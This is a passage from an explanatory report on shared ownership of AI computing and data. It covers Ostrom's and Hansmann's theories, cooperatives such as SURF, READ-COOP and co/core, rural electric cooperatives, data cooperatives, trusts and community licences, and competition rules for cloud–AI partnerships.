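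But a final training run is only a small part of what a frontier developer does. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 40 times as many as this run needs, and also used them for experiments and for serving customers. A joint laboratory would have to hire people who could match Anthropic's unpublished algorithms and pay for many failed experiments. Without those people and experiments, it might use as much compute as Anthropic on a final run and get a noticeably worse model.

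The members would also have to agree on where to put it. The gigafactory plan spreads up to seven sites over at least seven countries, which national parliaments would more readily support than one large site in another country. CERN's members accepted a single main site, but they mostly share scientific knowledge, which each can use without leaving less for the others. A strong AI model has commercial and military value, so the members would have more to argue about, including who could use it and whether to release its weights.

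Member countries would need a way to settle those arguments. Allocating votes by contribution may put the richest member in charge, but giving every country one vote leaves the richest members with less reason to contribute.

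## Cooperatives and consortia that share computing facilities

Universities, libraries and laboratories have shared computers for decades, though on a smaller scale than AI infrastructure. They have had to settle who pays for the machines, who gets time on them and how many votes each member has. Two theories help explain when such arrangements work. Elinor Ostrom studied how groups share a resource without ruining it. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asked when customers should own the business they buy from.

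### Sharing a cluster without ruining it

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herder. Each extra cow benefits its owner but leaves less grass for all the herders, so everyone keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

A cluster (a group of linked computers) has the same problem if nobody makes rules. Suppose ten laboratories share one. A researcher wants to run a job worth €500 to her laboratory, but it will delay other work and cost each of the ten laboratories €100. The total cost is €1,000, but her laboratory bears only €100, so she runs the job.

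Ostrom's answer was that Hardin had described open access, not a commons with its own members and rules. Some of the commons she studied had lasted for centuries, and she drew eight design principles from them. Garrido-Merchán restates these for AI in general, and a shared cluster could meet them as follows:

| Ostrom's principle | On a shared cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | a list of the members and of the machines they share |
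| Rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they give | a member that pays for a fifth of the cluster gets about a fifth of the time |
| Users can change the rules | members vote on prices and queue limits |
| Monitors who answer to the users | the operator records every job and shows all members the totals |
| Graduated sanctions | a lower place in the queue at first, suspension for repeat offenders |
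| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | a users' committee that can rule on a cancelled job within days |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | a legal form, such as a cooperative, that can own equipment |
| Nested layers in large systems | small clusters in universities, a larger one for the country |

A shared cluster is easier to protect than a fishery because its operator can exclude outsiders with passwords. But unused chip-hours can't be saved for later the way uncaught fish can, so the members need rules against waste as well as overuse.

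Software can enforce some of these rules. Slurm, a program that manages the queue on many research clusters, can use this formula to move members up or down:

fair-share factor = 2^(−*U*/*S*)

Here *S* is the member's share of the cluster and *U* is its share of recent use. For a member entitled to 20%, the factor is 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 after it has used 20%, and 0.25 after 40%. Older use gradually stops counting, so a heavy user's factor rises again if it waits. Members with a low factor can still use idle chips.

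### When customers should own their supplier

Ostrom's principles are about managing a resource that a group already has. Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) helps explain whether the group should buy the cluster in the first place. Every firm deals with investors, workers, suppliers and customers. Usually one of these groups owns the firm and the others deal with it by contract. Hansmann argued that ownership tends to go to the group that makes this total smallest:

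total cost = the owners' cost of owning the firm + everyone else's cost of dealing with it by contract

Buying from a supplier is expensive when it has market power, or when customers have built their work around its product and can't easily leave. Owning the supplier solves this, since customers gain nothing by overcharging themselves. But they then have to raise capital, bear the risk, supervise the managers and agree with one another.

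Suppose ten universities pay a cloud company €10 million a year for computing that costs €7.5 million to supply. If they owned a cluster, they would pay that €7.5 million themselves, plus €1 million for interest and risk and €500,000 for management and meetings, and would save €1 million a year. But if disagreements led them to buy the wrong machine and waste €2 million a year, renting would be cheaper.

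User ownership of AI computing should therefore work best when the members need similar things. A hospital that cares most about privacy, a physics department that needs ordinary processors and a start-up that wants the newest GPUs will disagree about what to buy. Investors disagree less, because they all want the firm to make money.

Demand also has to be steady. Suppose a chip costs its owners €1.50 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, and a cloud company rents out the same chip for €2.50. Owning is cheaper only if the chip is busy more than 60% of the time (1.50 ÷ 2.50). Pooling helps when members need the chips at different times. But members with similar needs often have the same deadlines, so the groups that find it easiest to agree may gain the least from pooling.

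Cooperatives have the most difficulty paying for expensive equipment that ages quickly. Members need money for a new machine about every five years, and a member that expects to leave before the next purchase has little reason to save for it. Outside investors usually want votes or profits, which members keep for themselves. On this theory, cooperatives should do well at buying together and running modest, specialised services, but should struggle to own large AI clusters.

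### Very few cases to test this on

There are only a handful of cases. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long search for cooperatives that develop and host their own AI tools for others to use. The researchers found one, READ-COOP, which several of them help to run. *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos, 2025) studies the same organisation and notes that research on cooperatives and AI is limited.

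Successes are also easier to find than failures, because surviving organisations keep publishing reports. One documented failure is CPUsage, a company founded in Portland, Oregon, in 2011 to share the spare power of people's computers. It ran out of money in 2014, according to Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026).

Terras and colleagues cite research in which 80.4% of cooperatives survived their first five years, compared with 44.1% of companies on average. But survival figures leave out groups that never raise enough money to start, and failing to raise that money may be the most common way for computing cooperatives to fail.

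### SURF

SURF, the Dutch cooperative for education and research, is the largest and oldest of the cooperatives considered here and traces its history to 1971. By its own count, it had 121 members in 2024: 49 vocational colleges, 36 universities of applied sciences, 14 research universities, 7 university medical centres and 15 others, mostly research organisations. EGI (2026), a European federation of research computing centres, confirms that the members own SURF.

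SURF's buying service fits Hansmann's theory well. It needs little capital and meets a need that nearly all members have. A single college has little bargaining power against Microsoft or Adobe, so SURF negotiates for all its members. It reports saving more than €200 million on licences, though that figure depends on what members would have paid separately, which nobody can observe.

SURF's supercomputer, Snellius, needed much more capital. It cost €20 million, of which the Dutch education ministry paid €18 million and SURF paid €2 million from its own funds, according to HPCwire's *Queen Maxima of the Netherlands Inagurates Supercomputer for Dutch Science*. Based on Josh You's estimate, Anthropic spends about €20 million on compute every five hours.

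Researchers at any Dutch institution can apply for time on the machine, generally through open calls such as the one run by NWO, the Dutch research council, so the members don't simply divide it among themselves. SURF processed requests for 992 projects in 2024. Members have more say over what SURF works on next. In December 2023, for example, their council agreed on the aims of a programme to make information about research more open, which gave a coordinator the mandate to plan it (SURF (2025)).

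Snellius also shows how quickly this kind of equipment ages. It replaced Cartesius, whose oldest processors dated from 2013. Those processors were past their economic life by the end of 2020, when SURF chose a supplier for Snellius, and a SURF manager told Computer Weekly that the same money would buy much more computing power.

Funding for replacements has not kept up with demand. NWO and SURF's *Reken er maar (niet meer) op* (roughly, "don't count on it (any more)", 2025) found that national budgets had hardly risen since 2019, while use of Snellius almost doubled between 2022 and 2024. The Netherlands had fallen from 7th to 20th in Europe for research supercomputing relative to the size of its economy. Snellius ranked 78th in the world, according to Dutch News' *Dutch science out for the count because of slow supercomputers* (2025).

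NWO and SURF wanted an extra €165 million a year for research computing, storage, networks and staff, so they had an interest in describing the situation as urgent. The rankings, however, come from a public list of supercomputers.

Members also keep a lot of computing under their own control. Universities decide who can use their own clusters, which are worth about €35 million a year, while national computing facilities get €20.5 million a year. This helps researchers, who can test a program on a small local cluster, move to Snellius when it works and then apply for LUMI, the much larger European machine in Finland. These local, national and European levels are much like Ostrom's nested layers.

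Member ownership hasn't stopped SURF from using the largest cloud companies. In a presentation for SURF, Teunissen (2025) divides the history of its cloud services into phases, including "Cloud Only" from 2016 to 2018, "Hyperscaling" from 2020 to 2023, and the current phase, "Sovereignty". A cooperative provides what its members want, and for years many of SURF's members wanted convenient cloud services.

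The next large Dutch machine will depend even more on governments. A consortium plans to build an AI factory in Groningen for €200 million, ten times the price of Snellius, with €70 million of it from Europe (Techzine's *The Netherlands to get AI factory thanks to €70 million from Europe*).

### The particle physicists' grid

Physicists who analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, share a grid of about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. Each centre keeps ownership of its machines, and funding bodies in each country pledge a certain amount of processing and storage. The experiments decide which work to run. CERN sends copies of the data to around ten large centres. Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, runs one of these with SURF.

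The members have very similar computing needs because they use much the same software on the same data. They can also estimate roughly how much computing they will need years ahead from the accelerator's schedule. The system has lasted, and according to Nikhef's *Scientific computing infrastructure gets big upgrade* (2026), it made the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson possible.

The difficulty is getting every country to keep contributing, since the members can't make one another buy more storage. NWO and SURF found that the Dutch centre's share of the grid's storage had halved since 2009. That share may have fallen without the Dutch removing any storage, because the grid as a whole was growing.

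A country that falls behind in computing equipment mainly loses influence. The Dutch research council NWO and the IT cooperative SURF warned that Dutch researchers were losing their say in international projects because they could offer less equipment. In July 2026, NWO granted €3.5 million for an upgrade led by Nikhef and SURF, with the national supercomputer Snellius as its hub (VU Amsterdam, 2026).

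Another shared project, the LOFAR radio telescope, has suffered from a lack of funding. The Netherlands leads LOFAR, but the amount of LOFAR data stored there fell by 30% between 2023 and 2025. NWO and SURF expected a fall of at least 60% by the end of 2026 without new funding.

AI companies would find the physicists' arrangement hard to copy, because two companies training rival models gain nothing from each other's computing jobs. Universities that want to train one open model together would find it easier.

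### READ-COOP

READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, runs Transkribus, a service that uses AI to read handwriting in historical documents. Users upload images of pages and can correct some of the results to train a model for a particular style of handwriting. By October 2024, READ-COOP had processed more than 90 million images. It had 227 members, of whom 45% were individuals and most of the rest were universities, libraries, archives and similar institutions.

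Members can buy a limited number of votes. An individual pays €250 for one share and gets one vote. An institution pays €1,000 per vote for up to five votes, and any further shares it buys carry no extra votes. Bittensor, the token network that Covenant AI left, has no such cap on the stake behind a validator's scores.

Membership fees cover very little of the cost. Individuals pay €62.50 a year and institutions pay €250, so 227 members bring in about:

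102 × €62.50 + 125 × €250 ≈ €38,000

That probably wouldn't pay for one engineer, and READ-COOP had the equivalent of about 21 full-time staff. It earns most of its money by selling credits for processing pages and taking on large transcription contracts. Members get discounts and some free credits, but READ-COOP's *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition* says it doesn't distribute profits.

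Hansmann's theory helps explain why users would want to own Transkribus. It leads its small market, and users can't take the models they train there to another provider. An investor-owned company could exploit that by raising prices. Member ownership reduces the incentive to do so, although eight of the 34 members who answered a 2023 survey still mentioned cost as a drawback. Users who aren't members have less protection, and there are about a thousand accounts for every voting member.

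Terras and colleagues consider READ-COOP's members unusually active, citing earlier research in which at least 95% of cooperative members took no part in governance. At READ-COOP's 2020 general meeting, 34 of 55 members (62%) were present or represented, compared with 75 of 255 (29%) in 2025. The proportion fell as the cooperative grew, but the number taking part more than doubled.

READ-COOP avoided the start-up costs that stop most computing cooperatives. Two research projects with €10.6 million in funding, mostly from the EU, had built its software before the cooperative began in 2019. The University of Innsbruck then provided office space and computers until the cooperative could support itself. READ-COOP has since moved off the university's computers and now has about 1.2 petabytes of storage, including backups. Terras and colleagues accept that this history may make it an outlier.

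The cooperative keeps its core software and models closed because it fears that a large AI company would copy them and take its customers. Some members dislike this policy. Members share the service on agreed terms, but outsiders can't download the software or models, which shows that a commons can be far from open access.

Because the members own READ-COOP, nobody can easily sell it to a large technology company. But it has no investor to turn to in a crisis, and could only ask members to buy more shares. It cut its staff slightly in early 2024, which reduced personnel costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. General-purpose AI models have become better at reading handwriting, so its main product faces stronger competition. It was still operating in 2026, with members in more than 35 countries (READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*).

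### co/core

A newer project, co/core, tries to avoid buying hardware by having people with spare computing power at home run open-weight models for one another. It resembles volunteer computing, except that users spend credits and can earn more by lending their machines. Graze, a company that builds software for the social network Bluesky and related services, launched it in June 2026, after an American export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

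Each new user gets a million credits, and one credit pays for roughly one token of a model's work. The owner of the machine that runs the model receives 95% of the payment. The other 5% goes into a common account, which co/core divides among active users every month. If the network handled 100 million tokens in a month, the account would collect 5 million credits, and an equal split among 200 active users would give each of them 25,000.

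The credits are useful only if enough people offer machines. Someone can spend the first million credits and leave without contributing anything, which goes against Ostrom's principle that members' use should match what they provide. If many people do this, the remaining users will have plenty of credits but will wait a long time to use them.

co/core calls itself a cooperative, but Graze's launch post contains no voting rule, and only one exchange matches users with machines. Silicon Florist points out one safeguard, which is that job records stay in the users' own accounts, so a competing exchange could use them too. Graze describes the project as an experiment and warns people not to trust it with confidential work. Its own test of success is steady daily use and machines that stay connected, but the launch post gives no figures for either.

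### What American farmers did about electricity

The United States has a much larger example of people buying infrastructure together. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Power companies saw little profit in building miles of line to reach a few customers. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for rural lines. Most power companies showed little interest in the loans, so farmers formed cooperatives, with one vote per member, and borrowed the money.

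From 1944 the loans carried 2% interest and could run for 35 years. By the early 1950s about nine in ten farms had electricity. Almost 900 electric cooperatives still exist, serving about 42 million people.

Hansmann's conditions fit this case well. Farms used electricity in similar ways, their demand was predictable, and a farmer who disliked the local supplier had no other to switch to. Cheap public loans then dealt with the shortage of capital.

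The same loans would do much less for a computing cooperative, because AI chips don't last 35 years. The yearly payment on a loan is:

payment = loan × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years. For each $1 million borrowed, taking 6% as an ordinary commercial rate, the payments would be:

| | At 6% | At 2% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line, paid off over 35 years | $69,000 | $40,000 | 42% |
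| AI chips, paid off over 5 years | $237,000 | $212,000 | 11% |

Most of the payment for chips covers their purchase price, so low interest rates hardly help. A government that wanted computing cooperatives to own up-to-date chips would probably have to pay for much of the equipment itself, as the Dutch ministry did with Snellius.

Computing cooperatives also face competition that the farmers' cooperatives didn't, because a university can rent from a cloud company in another country at short notice. If cloud prices fall, some members may leave, and those that remain will each have to repay more of the loan.

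Even electric cooperatives have had trouble with very large investments. Cajun Electric, a Louisiana cooperative that generated power for smaller ones, went bankrupt in 1994 after buying a share of a nuclear plant, and its members shared the loss.

The cable between computers may be computing's closest equivalent to a rural power line. SURF's network links all of its members through more than 13,000 kilometres of fibre-optic connections. SURF used to replace the network's electronics every five or six years, but the fibre can stay in the ground for decades, and every member needs it, whatever research they do.

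## Data cooperatives, trusts and community licences

AI developers need data as well as chips, so supporters of data cooperatives hope that people who own no chips could pool the data they already have and bargain with the companies that own the chips. Patients could contribute their medical histories, taxi drivers their fare records, and speakers of a small language recordings of their voices.

### Why data behaves differently from compute

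Unlike a chip, a dataset can serve thousands of users at once. But as Garrido-Merchán points out, checking it, storing it, documenting its origins and defending its licence all take time and money. A data cooperative therefore has to cover these expenses, even though anyone with access to its data can copy it for almost nothing.

Data is also hard to sell because it is cheap to copy. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that competition would drive the price of data close to zero. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on recording and checking speech, and sells copies to two companies for $60,000 each. If those companies can resell their copies, they will undercut the group, and a third customer will have no reason to pay $60,000. The group can prevent this only by restricting copying through secrecy,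 contracts or intellectual property law.

Once data has been copied, the people who made it can rarely get it back. When Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, agreed in 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some users deleted or altered their old answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts, since the users had posted under a licence they couldn't withdraw. Removing data from a trained AI model is even harder, because the only sure method is to retrain the model without it.

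Data about one person is often also data about others. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, give the example of someone who uploads their DNA to a family-history website and so exposes information about relatives who never agreed. They conclude that groups should decide about data together. But a cooperative's vote doesn't fully solve this, because some of the relatives won't be members.

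### Who decides, and who has to obey

Hardjono and Pentland's *Data Cooperatives* (2019) proposes a cooperative whose members each keep copies of their own data in a personal store, where they can add data, delete it or suspend access. The cooperative has a legal (fiduciary) duty to put its members' interests first. Its purpose is to analyse the data for their benefit, not to sell it. For example, it could show drivers whether others earn more on similar routes.

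Hardjono and Pentland wanted American credit unions to act as data cooperatives. These member-owned banks had almost 100 million members and already shared computer systems. Pentland argued that a hospital can easily put off one patient who asks for their records, but not an organisation that asks for 10,000 patients' records at once. Several states asked credit unions to consider the idea, but MIT Sloan reported that it had yet to catch on, and Pentland called credit unions "conservative".

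In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people transfer their legal rights over their data to trustees. The trustees would negotiate with companies on behalf of these people and owe them undivided loyalty. Delacroix and Lawrence think ordinary ownership suits data badly. They compare data to a river, where each landowner has rights over the water but has to respect the people upstream and downstream. They want many trusts with different aims, so that people can choose one that matches what they care about most, such as medical research or privacy.

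A community licence needs less organisation than a cooperative or a trust. The community attaches conditions to its data, and anyone who wants a copy has to accept them. Some licences draw on the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which give rights to a people as a whole as well as to individuals.

| Design | Who decides | Whom it binds | What people can do if it fails them |
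|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | members, normally with one vote each | its managers, and customers who sign its contracts | elect a new board or withdraw their data |
| Data trust | trustees, within the trust's written terms | the trustees, through their duty of loyalty | take the trustees to court or move to another trust |
| Community licence | the community, or a body that acts for it | anyone who accepts the licence | refuse further access or sue |

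None of these designs binds a company that got the same data somewhere else.

The names also do not reliably show who is in charge. Fink (2024) notes in *Data cooperative* that many organisations that call themselves data cooperatives are not legally cooperatives. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a data trust for a district it wanted to build in Toronto. It dropped the trust in 2019 after heavy criticism and the whole project in 2020. The example of a data commons in *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) is a collection of American environmental data that anyone can use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are partners in it and also rent out the computing power needed to analyse such large collections.

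### Training a model without collecting the data

Members may be willing to let a model learn from their data but not to hand the data over. Google researchers developed federated learning for this situation, and Google has used it to improve the word predictions on phone keyboards. It works much like DiLoCo, the training method that cuts traffic between machines, but its main purpose is to keep private data where it is. Each hospital in a group, for example, trains its own copy of the model on its patients' records and sends only the changed parameters to a central server. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and starts another round.

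If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ records, all the hospitals together have *n*, and *w*ₖ is the hospital's trained copy, then:

new *w* = the sum of (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × *w*ₖ over all hospitals

Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans and return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. Weighted by each hospital's share of the scans, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

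Federated learning has worked for medical models. In 2022 Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported using it to train a model to outline brain tumours on the scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Each site kept its own scans, which few hospitals would have sent abroad in such numbers. The model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove 33% better than a model trained only on public data.

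Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the parameters a participant sends. Engineers reduce this risk by adding random noise to the parameters or by encrypting them so that the server sees only the total across participants. Hardjono and Pentland suggest a stricter rule for cooperatives, under which outsiders submit a program and the cooperative checks it and releases only answers about groups of people.

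Federated learning does not determine who owns the resulting model. Whoever runs the server normally chooses the model and receives the finished version. Phone owners who help improve Google's keyboard get better predictions, but no vote on what Google does with the model. Hospitals can agree to own a model jointly, but they need a contract and machines that can train it. Such machines are easy to get for a tumour model but very expensive for a large language model.

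### Patients and drivers

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide which research projects can use it. It also helps people in other regions set up their own non-profit cooperatives, which act as fiduciaries for their members, according to Public Seminar's *Data cooperatives for pandemic times*. In one project, people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms in an app. MIDATA doesn't pay people for data, partly because payment might push poorer people into sharing more than they want to. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, has a similar purpose. Both give patients more say over medical research, but neither was meant to get money from technology companies.

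Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for people who drive for companies such as Uber and DoorDash, came closer to testing data as a business. Drivers connected its free app to their work accounts, and it recorded their hours, mileage and pay so they could see which times and places paid best. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, users could become members, receive a share of any profits and serve on the elected board. The cooperative sold summaries of the pooled data to city governments (Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021)) and won an award from a Mozilla fund for new data projects (Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*).

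Driver's Seat didn't last in its original form. In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed its main challenges as finding funding and competing for market share, and described its achievements in the past tense. By late that year the project had moved to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton University that now runs the app (Hsieh, Rao and colleagues, 2024, *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*). The app is still free, and drivers who use it can contribute to research (Workers' Algorithm Observatory, *WAO Driver's Seat*).

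The same research group had more success with data as political evidence. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate how much of each fare the companies keep:

take rate = (what the passenger pays − what the driver gets) ÷ what the passenger pays

If a passenger pays $30 and the driver gets $18, the take rate is 40%. One driver can't tell whether that is typical, so the researchers combined data from more than 76,000 trips by 45 drivers over 18 months.

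In June 2024 Colorado passed a law that makes the companies disclose their take rates and report data to the state twice a year. Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado’s Success* calls it the first state law of its kind. Union organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the data had helped shape the bill and get it passed. The organisers were not neutral, and 45 volunteers may not be typical of Colorado's drivers. But their account is plausible, because Hsieh and colleagues note that governments trying to regulate this kind of work have very little data on it. The drivers got the information by persuading legislators, not by withholding their data from Uber, which already had all of it.

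### Speech data with and without conditions

Te Hiku Media, a radio station owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has the best-known community licence. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software, which it later reported to be 92% accurate. The New Zealand government provided much of the money, granting the station's language project NZ$13 million over seven years.

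Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings to outside technology companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so the station looks after the data for the community but doesn't own it. Anyone who wants access must respect Māori values, use the data only as the speakers agreed, and pass the benefits back to Māori people. The station therefore controls the data and the software, although it trained the software on Nvidia chips, as almost everyone else does.

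In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI listed about 1,400 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence covered only its own recordings, and OpenAI hadn't needed access to them.

Scraped data isn't always a good substitute, though. OpenAI found that most of Whisper's supposed 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data was English that its software had mislabelled. Nicole and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can properly check the quality of data collected on this scale. A community that checks its own recordings can offer better data, at least until a large company decides the language is worth the effort.

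Mozilla started Common Voice in 2017 to collect recordings of speech. Volunteers read sentences aloud, other volunteers check them, and Mozilla puts the recordings in the public domain. By the end of 2024 the collection had more than 30,000 hours in over 130 languages. Small research groups could use it to build speech software for languages that companies had ignored, but the largest companies could also use it and owed the volunteers nothing. Nvidia voluntarily gave the project $1.5 million in 2021.

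Mozilla has since added a marketplace, the Mozilla Data Collective, where communities can set their own conditions, decide who can download their data and charge for it. The marketplace became the only official source of Common Voice in October 2025. Earlier copies are still in circulation, and people who have them can keep using them, so the new conditions matter mostly for future recordings.

### Charging for Wikipedia

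Wikipedia's licence lets anyone, including companies that train AI models, copy its articles as long as they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, nevertheless sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise to large users. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had also become customers.

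These companies pay for a fast, reliable feed of the latest changes, in a format that suits their software. Scraping the site instead is slower for them and expensive for the Foundation, which said in April 2025 that bots caused 65% of its most costly traffic. Wikimedia can't take back the articles that companies have already copied, but it can slow down scrapers and charge for the feed of future changes.

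In the year to June 2024, before it announced most of those customers, Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2% of the Foundation's income. The money helps pay for servers but gives Wikipedia little influence over Google. The volunteers who write the articles don't vote on the contracts, though they help choose some of the Foundation's trustees.

### How many data cooperatives survive

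Nobody has published a reliable survival rate for data cooperatives. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025) studied six of them and found four things that affected whether they lasted: money, local circumstances, whether members had a good enough reason to join, and dependence on large companies' platforms. The study suggests why data cooperatives fail, but six cases are too few to estimate how often they do.

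Driver's Seat had at least two of these problems. It struggled to raise money, and its app relied on data from the companies whose drivers it served. It also gave its main product away, so cities and funders had to pay for something that mostly benefited drivers.

Larger counts mix data cooperatives with other organisations. *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* (Tortorici, 2025) covers cooperatives that sell goods or services online, most of which don't exist to manage data. The main directory listed 643 projects in 53 countries, but labelled only 295 as cooperatives and included some inactive projects. Of the 86 organisations that answered Tortorici's survey, 27 counted as active platform cooperatives. Some of the other 59 were a different kind of organisation, so 59 is not a count of failed cooperatives.

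Lists of examples can also go out of date quickly. Public Seminar's representative cases of data cooperatives included Driver's Seat and LBRY, a blockchain-based video-sharing company. LBRY began shutting down in 2023 after losing a case brought by the American securities regulator.

### Is it data or compute that makes firms powerful?

Bargaining with data makes sense only if large companies' power depends on data. *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) models firms that use AI to turn raw data into knowledge. Extra raw data overwhelms a firm with too little AI and makes it worse off. The model predicts that better computing helps firms with a lot of data more than it helps others. It also predicts that access to already processed data can substitute for computing power, which helps smaller firms compete and reduces concentration.

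Mihet and colleagues tested these predictions on data from 2000 to 2023. They used two events that changed what firms could do with data: the launch of Amazon's cloud business in 2006 and the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The results supported both predictions. They suggest that making computing cheap for everybody, for example through a broad voucher scheme, could help data-rich firms most unless smaller firms also get usable data.

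Vincent and colleagues seem to argue the opposite, that publishing data strengthens whoever has the most capital to exploit it, usually the largest companies. Both arguments could hold if theirs applies to raw data and the other to processed data. A huge dump of web pages is most useful to a company with enough chips and engineers to clean it, while a small, well-labelled collection saves a newcomer that work. Common Voice is closer to the second kind, so releasing it may have done more for small developers than for Google.

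This evidence supports sharing processed data, but it doesn't show that people can make large companies accept their terms by withholding data. Other economists, including Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, interviewed in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, also doubt that having a lot of data is enough to create market power. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that the dominant companies gain their advantage by combining data from several markets. If so, a drivers' cooperative that withheld its data from Google would remove only one of Google's many sources.

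### What happens when people withhold their data

A data strike by one person achieves nothing, and even a large group may achieve little. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues at OpenAI found that, when a language model is large enough, its error depends on the amount of training text roughly like this:

error ∝ (amount of text)^−0.095

By this formula, removing 1% of the text raises the error by about 0.1%, removing half raises it by 7%, and removing nine-tenths raises it by 24%. A cooperative with 1% of the world's text would therefore have hardly any leverage over a general chatbot. It would have much more if it held nearly all the good data for one task, as Te Hiku did for Māori speech.

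Even then, the price depends on what else the buyer can get:

highest price = profit with the data − profit with the best substitute

If a collection of medical conversations would add $10 million to a company's profits, but using scraped web pages instead would add $9 million, the company won't pay more than $1 million for the conversations. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise people who produce information to block scraping before negotiating.

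Developers can also make their own substitute, synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. It made up about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model released in 2024. Synthetic data works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Experiments have shown that models get worse if each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, but mixing in real data largely prevents this. Synthetic data can't supply facts that the model has no access to, such as what Uber paid drivers in Denver last week. Cooperatives therefore have more to bargain with if their data is recent, private and hard to guess.

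So far, the large payments have mostly gone to organisations that already controlled access to data or held copyright. Reddit reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google for posts that its users wrote for free. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 titles. The authors acted together, but as claimants in a class action. Their leverage came from copyright law and from how Anthropic had obtained the books, since the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. The settlement would have paid for about two weeks of Anthropic's computing at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026.

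Writers or drivers who agree on a price together may also break competition law, which often treats such agreements as cartels. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create an exemption for groups that bargain over data. They accept that a group of sellers could also become too powerful.

A cooperative that gains bargaining power still has to decide whom to sell to. Suppose a dataset would earn a market leader an extra $10 million. If a small rival got it instead, the rival would earn $20 million from it and the leader would lose $50 million in business. The rival can offer up to $20 million, but the leader can offer up to $60 million for an exclusive licence, mostly to keep the data from the rival. Selling to the leader would therefore pay members the most but leave the market more concentrated.

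Vincent and colleagues suggest avoiding this with a licence that is free for everybody except the market leaders, who would have to negotiate. Members would have to give up the exclusive deal, and with it up to $60 million in this example. That would be hard for a cooperative already short of money, as Driver's Seat was.

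## Laws and rules that limit private owners

Cooperatives, public programmes and data trusts all have to assemble something of their own before they can bargain. A law can leave every chip with its present owner and forbid some of the things the owner does with it. Four kinds of rule come up most often, and each removes a different form of control:

| Rule | What the owner can no longer do | What the owner keeps |
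|---|---|---|
| Merger and partnership review | gain control of another company by buying into it | whatever it built itself or already controls |
| Right to switch provider | hold customers by making it expensive to leave | the right to set prices and turn customers away |
| Duty to serve on equal terms | favour its own products or chosen customers | the machines and the income from renting them |
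| Forced separation | run a cloud and compete with the cloud's customers | one of the two businesses |

### Partnerships that aren't mergers

Competition authorities can block takeovers, but the biggest deals between cloud companies and AI developers were investments, not takeovers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over information even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to study the three partnerships, and a year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the report, the cloud providers, which all build AI models of their own, had invested more than $20 billion. In return they got shares, part of the developers' revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control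 and to be the exclusive supplier.

The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion on condition that the developer spends $3 billion of it on that company's machines. The investor then gets its shares for $1 billion plus the cost of running the machines, and the developer builds its software around those machines.

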